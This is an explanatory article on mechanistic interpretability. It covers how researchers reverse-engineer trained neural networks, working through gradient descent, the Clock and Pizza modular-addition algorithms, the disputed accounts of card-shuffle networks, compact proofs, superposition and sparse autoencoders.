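# Testing the tools that read neural networks: interpretability without a design to check against

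## Why does nobody know in advance what algorithm a trained network runs?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by analysing its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of them. Developers don't set these numbers by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs are good. The method the network ends up using to translate a sentence or add two numbers is a by-product of that adjustment, and nobody writes it down. Researchers try to work out the method afterwards, but they have no design document to check their answer against.

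### What developers choose, and what training does with it

Developers settle four things before training starts. The architecture fixes the operations, their order and the number of weights. The training objective is a formula that scores the outputs. In the main phase of training a language model, the score depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that came next in a text. The data supply the examples. The optimiser is the rule for changing the weights based on the score. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives much the same list for the models his company, Anthropic, develops, and adds that their internal mechanisms "emerge organically" from these ingredients.

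None of the four is an algorithm for the task. For example, suppose a network with two neurons, P and Q, has to output the larger of two non-negative numbers, *a* and *b*. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Here the function leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The network's output is a weighted sum of the two activations, so the network has six weights in all, which start at arbitrary values.

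With inputs *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, P computes 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, Q computes 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, and the output is 0.5 × 1.2 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.4. The right answer is 2, so the objective, squared error, is (1.4 − 2)² = 0.36. Gradient descent, the basic optimiser, computes how fast the error would change if each weight alone increased slightly. This rate is called the gradient. For the weight from P to the output, it is 2 × (1.4 − 2) × 1.2 = −1.44, which is negative because raising the weight slightly lowers the error. Gradient descent then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient (here, 0.05 times the gradient) from each weight.

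| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to P | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.56 |
| *b* to P | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.23 |
| *a* to Q | 0.1 | −2.4 | 0.22 |
| *b* to Q | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.66 |
| P to output | 0.5 | −1.44 | 0.572 |
| Q to output | 1.0 | −0.96 | 1.048 |

With the new weights, the same input gives 1.925, and the error falls from 0.36 to about 0.006. But nothing in the step specifies a method for finding the larger number. The network could find it in at least two simple ways. P could compute *a* − *b* (or zero, if that is negative) while Q passes on *b*, so that their sum is always the larger number. Or P could pass on *a* while Q computes *b* − *a* (or zero, if that is negative). Both ways need a negative weight into one of the neurons, as does every exact solution, because without one neither neuron ever cuts off at zero and the network can only compute a weighted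 sum. The step raised all six weights, so it reduced the error while moving the weight that has to become negative, whichever one that is, in the wrong direction.

The next example may undo some of this. With both inputs at 3, the updated network outputs about 4.12 where the answer is 3, and the following step lowers all six weights again. After thousands of such steps, the network may end up with either recipe or an imprecise version of one. Both recipes have an error of exactly zero, so the objective doesn't favor either, and the outcome depends on the starting values and the order of the examples. A developer could fix those too, which would make the result repeatable, but finding out what the network had learned would still take a training run and an investigation.

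Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who has led much of this research, likes to say that people grow neural networks. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), which also includes an interview with Olah, he compares the architecture to a scaffold and the objective to the light that a plant grows towards. Amodei credits him with the now familiar description of these systems as "grown more than they are built".

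### The parts of a transformer

Larger networks arrange their neurons in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. The two main components of a transformer are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head moves information from one position to another. For each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, then uses those weights to combine information from them. A feed-forward layer contains the neurons and processes each position separately.

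Both kinds of part add their output to the list of numbers at a position. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *h*(*l*) is the list at one position after layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is what the attention heads of that layer added, and *f*(*l*) is what the feed-forward layer added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a term that the review takes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The sum is convenient for anyone looking inside. It splits exactly into the starting value plus one contribution per part, so a researcher can take out a single contribution, or swap it for another, and run the rest of the network to see what changes. It is also the only route by which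 parts influence one another across layers and positions, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out as a formal proposition.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a small algorithm made of these parts. In the programming language Python, quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In a network that OpenAI trained on Python code, two neurons in the earliest layer produce one signal for the presence of any quotation mark and another for its type. An attention head ten layers later uses the presence signal to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the network predicts the matching mark. The network could still do this after the researchers removed everything else, but it failed when they deleted these few connections.

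OpenAI had forced most of that network's weights to be zero, so each neuron had a few dozen connections instead of the thousands typical of an ordinary network. The developers specified this restriction, but doing so did not tell them the algorithm, and the researchers had to prune the network for each task to find it. OpenAI reports that large parts of the computation in even these small networks remain uninterpreted.

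Developers do know some things beforehand, though. A feed-forward layer has no access to other positions, so any method of closing a quotation correctly must use an attention head somewhere. Experience with other networks helps too. Olah says that he and his colleagues found curve-detecting units in every vision network they examined. Such expectations narrow the search for parts, but developers can't tell from them how a given network combines the parts into an answer.

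### Readable numbers, missing explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us", even though anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight exactly, record every activation on any input, change one of them and run the network again. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. TIME, reporting on Anthropic's research in March 2025, contrasted the fuzzy picture from a brain scan with a network in which every computational step is open to inspection.

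A complete list of the multiplications behind one answer is accurate, but it doesn't explain how the network works, so it is useless for most of what people want to know, such as whether the network would answer a reworded question the same way. In the two-neuron network, a reader can work out the explanation by eye. Weights of 1 and −1 into a neuron mean "*a* minus *b*", which is an explanation because everyone knows what *a* and *b* are. One layer further in, a neuron's inputs are the activations of other neurons, and the reader doesn't yet know what those mean. Olah makes this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) with the line of code y = x + 5, which is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for.

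Testing a network on inputs can't replace studying its inside, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts just ten tokens long. Mathematicians call this rapid growth the curse of dimensionality, and Olah bases his case for studying weights on it. However many weights there are, they form a finite description that covers all inputs, as a program's code does. People who reverse engineer unfamiliar software rely on this when they work out what a program will do on inputs nobody has tried.

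### The compiled program without a source

Olah built the 2022 essay around this comparison with software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of instructions for a processor that people can hardly read. A reverse engineer starts from the binary and works backwards. In Olah's comparison, the weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. A neuron, or a direction in activation space (a particular combination of neurons), corresponds to a variable in the program.

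Someone reverse-engineering a program must first work out which parts of memory form a single variable, and then what that variable represents. Olah regards the equivalent job in networks, splitting activations into pieces that a person can understand one at a time, as arguably the central task of interpretability. He expects reverse-engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. It may be harder, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, while memory in ordinary software is usually tidy, partly because hardware handles whole bytes efficiently.

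In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares writing software with training a neural network. A software team starts with goals or a design document, writes source code and compiles it. A team that trains a network goes straight from an objective to the parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Olah says mechanistic interpretability aims to turn those parameters into something like source code.

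People who analyse malicious software rarely have its source code, but they know that a person wrote it. They can therefore expect the program to have variables, functions and a purpose that a person could state. They can also test their tools by writing a program of their own, compiling it, running the tools on the binary and comparing the result with the source. A network trained on ordinary data has no source to compare against. It may not even have a source-like description short enough for anyone to read, because the training objective measured its errors without regard to legibility.

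Olah responds by working from the bottom up. In the podcast he argues against deciding beforehand what must be inside a network, because gradient descent found solutions that people did not know how to write. This is sensible, but a researcher with no firm expectation of what a tool should find will have trouble noticing when it shows something that is not there.

### Decompose, describe, validate

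Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, divide reverse-engineering into three steps. To decompose a network is to split it into parts that a researcher can study separately: neurons, attention heads, or combinations that some other tool picks out. To describe a part is to say what it does in the computation, including what makes it active and what effect it has further on. To validate is to check that the description is true. (The review also covers work in the opposite direction, which starts from a concept and looks for the parts of the network that carry it.)

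The lack of a specification causes the most trouble in validation. Suppose the trained two-neuron network starts from *a* and adds any excess of *b* over *a*, so Q computes *b* − *a* when *b* is larger and zero otherwise. A researcher uses a tool to describe Q from a batch of examples in which *a* happens to be 0, and the tool returns "Q reports the value of *b*". This description is correct for every example in the batch, but it predicts an activation of 3 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, and the real activation is 2.

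In this example, anyone can look at the two weights into Q and see what went wrong. Researchers cannot do this deep inside a language model, where the same mismatch has several possible causes. The description may be wrong, the part may be so badly chosen that no short description would fit it, or the tool may be unsound and would have produced a confident description of anything. A perfect match is hardly more reassuring, because the researcher cannot tell whether the examples would have exposed a mistake.

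A known design would let researchers tell these possibilities apart. They could try the tool on a system whose design is known, count how often it is right, and trust it that much on other systems, much as neuroscientists once tried their methods on a microprocessor. Without a design, researchers tend to judge a finding by the tool that produced it and the tool by how plausible its findings look, so each test is a test of both together. Sharkey and colleagues discuss two partial remedies, which are benchmarks for the tools and "model organisms", networks set aside for close study.

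People have long doubted interpretability research. Olah began his 2023 talk by recalling that a colleague of many years had told him, matter-of-factly, that all of it is "bullshit". He then described the most thorough check his group had carried out, on the curve detectors of a vision network called InceptionV1. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, removed that part, and wrote a replacement by hand based on their understanding. If a handmade replacement behaves like the original, the description behind it captured at least enough to reproduce that behavior.

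## What does a complete reverse-engineering look like, and was the first answer right?

Nobody has a formula for how strongly a curve detector should respond to an image, which limits how exactly anyone can check a handmade replacement for one. Arithmetic is easier to check because every question has one right answer, and if the problem is small, researchers can try every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) claimed to have fully reverse-engineered a network that solves such a problem. Their account has held up well for that network, but it is a poor guide to what other networks do with the same problem. When researchers studied a slightly harder problem, two teams reported different algorithms.

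### Addition on a circle

The problem is modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock, it is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used a "clock" with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 gives 13, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score counts as its output. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

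The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Memorised answers can't explain the accuracy on unseen pairs, so the network must have acquired some method.

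According to Nanda and colleagues, the method is to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. The network stores each number *a* as the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*. These values sit in the embedding, the list of numbers that a network looks up for each token. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, fixes how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

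cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the score of each candidate answer *c* is

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and that happens when *c* is the right answer.

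This is easy to follow by hand with modulus 7 and *k* = 1. To add 5 and 4, start with their coordinates on the circle, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The result, (−0.22, 0.97), is the position of 9, which on this circle is also the position of 2. The scores are:

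| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The real network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If the frequencies had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

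### The evidence for the waves

The first clue was that everything in the network was periodic. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those six. In an arbitrary lookup table, the strength would have been spread over all 56.

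They then looked at the weights that turn neuron activations into scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights almost perfectly. As the identities require, the activations along each direction matched the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), which explained between 93% and 98% of their variation. The cosine formula for the final scores explained 95% of the variation in those scores.

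A good fit could still describe something that the network computes but doesn't use. So the researchers removed parts of the computation (ablation) and measured the change in the loss, the error that training reduces. The initial loss was tiny, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised it significantly. Removing all the other frequencies together lowered it by 70%, so whatever else the network was computing did slight harm. When the researchers kept only the part of the neurons' activations that lay along the ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only that part, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

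The explanation also showed that the network was gradually shifting to the waves well before its test accuracy jumped, which the accuracy curves had hidden. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from earlier versions of the network. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the removal hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, although the ordinary losses on training and test pairs barely moved. Test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, erased the memorised answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats this as the most complete demonstration of a measure that tracks such hidden progress. It also notes the usual limitation that researchers derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions. Nanda and colleagues therefore could not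 have predicted when the jump would come.

The identities need products, such as cos(*wa*) times cos(*wb*), but a neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula containing such products, but left open how the neurons produce them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) summarises later work by Yip and colleagues (2024), who found that the neurons can be understood as doing numerical integration, which approximates a smooth quantity by adding up many small pieces. This fills a gap in the original account without contradicting it.

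### The same sums by another method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with modulus 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. They then trained one whose attention weights could not vary with the input. It also placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

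The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the circle with seven numbers, 5 sits at 257° and 4 at 206°, so their midpoint lies at 231°, 0.90 of the way from the centre to the rim. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 7, which is 2, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 51°, 0.62 of the way to the rim. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to the lines look like slices of pizza.

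The angle of the line is half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough to do this, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply because its weights depend on one input and scale information from another.

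The weak spot of the Pizza is a pair of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On the seven-number circle, 3 and 6 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where all the lines meet. In the formula for the score of a candidate *c*, this appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock therefore gives the right answer the same score for 5 + 4 as for 3 + 6, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 3 + 6. When one circle gives the right answer a low score, circles with other frequencies can make up for it. When Zhong and colleagues cut their Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

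They used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They took the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, and divided it by the spread over all pairs. The ratio is low if the score depends mostly on the difference, as it does in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also compared the effects of nudging the two embeddings. The Pizza uses only their average, so a nudge to either has the same effect on a score, whereas in the Clock the effect of nudging one depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

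Much of the evidence that first suggested the Clock is also consistent with the Pizza, because both use circles and a few frequencies. Once the researchers had isolated a single circle in the Pizza network, even the Clock's formula for the scores explained about 75% of the variation. The Pizza formula explained 99%, but if nobody had tried it, 75% would have looked like respectable support for the Clock. The evidence for the Clock is stronger in Nanda's network, where its formula explained 95%, and Zhong and colleagues accept the Clock for networks of that kind.

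Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of variable attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became more variable. Some networks may mix the two. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings that met a strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which they left largely unexplained. Researchers have kept looking for a description that covers every network on this task, as in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

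### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Addition on a circle is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards are another example, though the order of two shuffles usually matters. A network can learn to take two shuffles as input and output the single shuffle that has the same effect.

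Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use a general version of the Clock. A square table of numbers, called a matrix, can represent a rotation, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rotation. Every group has sets of matrices that work like this, called representations. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations mattered. One gives each shuffle +1 if it amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number. The other gives each shuffle a matrix with four rows and four columns. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix. The candidate's score is the sum of the diagonal of that last product, and the right answer scores highest.

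The evidence looked much like that for modular addition. The predicted scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the real ones. Chughtai and colleagues could extract the product matrices from the neurons' activations with almost no error. When they removed the product of the larger matrices, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. A possible warning sign was that, in the neurons they assigned to the larger matrices, the product accounted for only 11% of the variation, while each of the two inputs separately accounted for nearly 40%. They treated the remainder as something the network ignores, and their ablations supported this.

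Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, training 128 networks on five-card shuffles and 100 on six-card shuffles. They found no sign that any of the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the trivial case of +1 and −1. They proposed instead that the networks use simple facts about where cards go.

Suppose the question is whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1 after two shuffles. It depends on where the first shuffle sends that card, and on which place the second shuffle fills place 1 from. If these are the same place, the card arrives. In the example that Stander and colleagues give, a neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the five possible places in the first shuffle, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the same places in the second. The total is zero exactly when the places match. A positive total makes the neuron active and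 rules out that the card has arrived. A negative total becomes zero, so it looks the same as a match, and the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to catch those cases. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and together they identify the whole shuffle. A set of shuffles that all send a given card to a given place is an example of a coset, hence the name of the account. (The networks also used other, less intuitive kinds of coset.)

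The coset account predicts that a neuron's summed input takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this, but the prediction held for the overwhelming majority of neurons. Stander and colleagues also changed the neurons to output the absolute value of their summed input. If a neuron detects whether that sum is zero, this change should help, because negative sums no longer produce an output of zero. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

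Stander and colleagues could also explain why the matrix formula had fitted the scores. The sum of the diagonal rises with the number of cosets a candidate shares with the right answer, so a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that resemble that sum. They could not replicate the finding that the neurons calculate matrix products. Both teams had studied the same kind of network on a task whose mathematics is well understood, and both had supported their explanations with ablations. Stander and colleagues concluded that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

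### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a stricter test that turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network answers at least a certain share of all inputs correctly. Running the network on every input proves its accuracy exactly and takes no understanding, but it is slow. An explanation allows shortcuts. For example, if a network ignores the order of its inputs, the proof need not check every order. The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a mistaken explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

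Their test case was a one-layer transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head gives much more weight to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks and tried 102 ways of writing the proof, including these:

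| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its paths, ignore order, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof lowers the bound by less than five percentage points for a roughly four-million-fold saving. With still shorter proofs, the bound drops quickly, because they rely more heavily on an explanation that is only approximately true. As the method requires, networks whose attention was closer to the simple description tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same length. The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one trick for adding two quantities more carefully, the 70.2%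 in the last row falls to 34.9%.

Wu and colleagues applied this test to the dispute over shuffles and found that every network they examined had the properties both earlier teams had reported. But neither account explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the step that multiplies the matrices as a black box. The coset account allows many choices of numbers that cancel in the right cases, including some that would also come close to zero in the wrong cases and ruin the network's accuracy.

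Wu and colleagues found the missing structure in a small set of points. For the four-by-four matrices, the set consists of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrices rearrange these points just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of points has its own neuron or group of neurons. The sum of their contributions to a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. In an ideal network of this kind, checking one pair of shuffles is therefore equivalent to checking all 14,400.

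This also solved a puzzle left by Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one four-dimensional representation far more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set of points for the one learned less often has ten points, so that representation needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the other.

For the proofs, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. A proof based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for all of them. A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as trying every input. The bounds were near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the failures were networks that deviate from the explanation, for instance because some of the pairs are missing. Among the 55 networks where the researchers found no such deviation, the average bound was 91.7%.

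The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems. An informal explanation has to be translated into a proof, and Wu and colleagues, who did the translation, had a rival explanation of their own. They concede that their translation may have been needlessly pessimistic, and they regard a poor bound as weak evidence against an explanation and a high bound as much stronger evidence for one. They think the reverse is true of interventions like those of Stander and colleagues, where a success is only weak evidence for an explanation. When they repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, the results were in the same direction as before.

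*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability work, rates compact proofs highly because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity. It lists Jaburi and colleagues (2025) among those who have extended the method. The method is still far from applicable to language models. A proof needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for sums and shuffles but not for most of what people ask chatbots. The networks that Gross and colleagues tested also had only one layer and no neurons.

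Gross and colleagues worry most about how small errors add up. Their explanation simplifies several matrices in the attention head, and each simplification introduces a small error. In the real network, these errors mostly don't reinforce one another. But without an explanation of why they don't, a proof has to allow for the worst combination, which makes the resulting error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Even in a network with a single layer, this made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens, which would mean giving up the guarantee.

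## Should a network be described by its neurons or by parts that another tool finds?

The two teams that disagreed about how networks combine card shuffles had looked at different parts of the same kind of network. Chughtai and colleagues searched for matrix products spread over many neurons, while Stander and colleagues found some of their best evidence in the summed inputs of single neurons. Researchers have to choose which parts to study before they can describe what a part does or test it by ablation, which means removing it. If the chosen part mixes pieces of two mechanisms, removing it will damage both.

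Neurons are the obvious choice because the function that turns negative totals into zero acts on each neuron separately. This makes a neuron a real unit of the computation in a way that an arbitrary mixture of neurons is not. But the network that added numbers on a circle was easiest to understand through ten directions in activation space, each a mixture of many neurons. The mathematics of the task suggested which mixtures to try, and there is no such guide for language models. Since 2020 most researchers have come to think that a language model's neurons are the wrong place to start, although one of the people who persuaded them changed his mind in October 2026.

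### Cats, cars and superposition

In 2020 Olah and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, an article about the vision network InceptionV1. It made three speculative claims, which *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* lists: features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The simplest direction is a single neuron, and many neurons in InceptionV1, such as the curve detectors, each seemed to represent one feature.

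Neuron 4e:55 responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. Some neurons in language models look even stranger. In one small model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

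If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could handle at most 1,000 concepts, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered as an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that networks get around this limit by giving features overlapping directions.

For example, suppose a network stores three features, A, B and C, in two activations, which may be negative. It gives the features directions 120° apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.50, 0.87) and C at (−0.50, −0.87). It then stores the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the stored sum by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero.

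| Features present | Stored point | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the readings are exact, because its overlap with each of the other two directions gives −0.5, which the last step turns into zero. With two present, both of their readings drop by half, and with all three, every reading is zero. So the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store and recover more features than they had dimensions. The networks learned arrangements like this triangle when the features were rare, but kept only the most important features when they were common.

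Someone who studied only the first of the two activations would find that A raises it and that B and C both lower it, and would call it polysemantic. The problem would be the choice of parts, because each of the three directions has a single meaning.

Real language models have overlapping directions in at least one place, the output layer. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, who examined this layer in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The layer holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 numbers per position, so it can't keep all the directions at right angles. Liu and colleagues found that the models represent every token, rather than representing the common ones cleanly and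 neglecting the others. They also found that the overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* of the model grows, as their version of the toy model predicts.

This is good evidence of crowding in the residual stream, the transformer's running sum. It provides little evidence about the neurons in the feed-forward layers, where researchers had found the puzzling mixtures. Superposition among neurons would make them polysemantic, but a neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons, such as nobody having thought of the right description.

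### How a sparse autoencoder looks for parts

If superposition is right, researchers have to find the hidden directions, and for several years their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that takes the activations *x* from one place in a larger network and rewrites them as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. It does this in two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

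*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The SAE first multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights *W*ₑ, adds a list of offsets *b*ₑ and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. This gives *f*, a list with one strength for each item in the dictionary. The SAE then multiplies each item's direction, which is a column of *W*_d, by its strength. It adds up the results and a second list of offsets *b*_d to get the reconstruction *x̂*. For a place in Llama 3 8B where *x* has 4,096 numbers, a dictionary might have 131,072 items, of which only a few dozen should be active at once.

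Training adjusts all of these weights and offsets to make the following loss small, while the larger network stays as it is:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. On its own it rewards keeping all the information, in whatever form. The second term adds up the strengths and multiplies the total by a number λ that the researcher chooses. It rewards using few items, and using them weakly. (Researchers also fix the length of the directions. Otherwise training could make every strength tiny and every direction long, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.)

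In the triangle example, the two terms conflict even when the SAE has already learned the directions A, B and C. With λ = 0.2 and only A present, a strength *s* gives a loss of (1 − *s*)² + 0.2*s*. The loss is lowest at *s* = 0.9, where it is 0.19, so the SAE's strength for A is 10% too low.

When A and B are both present, the best choice is a strength of 0.8 for each, with a loss of 0.36. Suppose that the dictionary has room for a fourth item and that A and B often occur together. An item pointing at (0.50, 0.87), the sum of the two features, can represent both on its own at a strength of 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.19. Training will therefore tend to add an item for "A and B", even though the network may store the two separately and use them separately in later layers. The loss depends only on the activations at one place, and on how accurately and with how little total strength the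 dictionary can reconstruct them.

Some researchers have changed the loss to deal with this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains the dictionary to preserve the network's output when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This penalises an SAE for losing information that the network uses. But two dictionaries can preserve the output equally well and still divide the activations into different parts.

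### What the dictionaries leave out, and how they vary

A dictionary never reproduces the activations perfectly, and what it leaves out can matter. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million items on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. The dictionary lacks whatever information accounts for that difference, so studying the dictionary alone won't reveal it.

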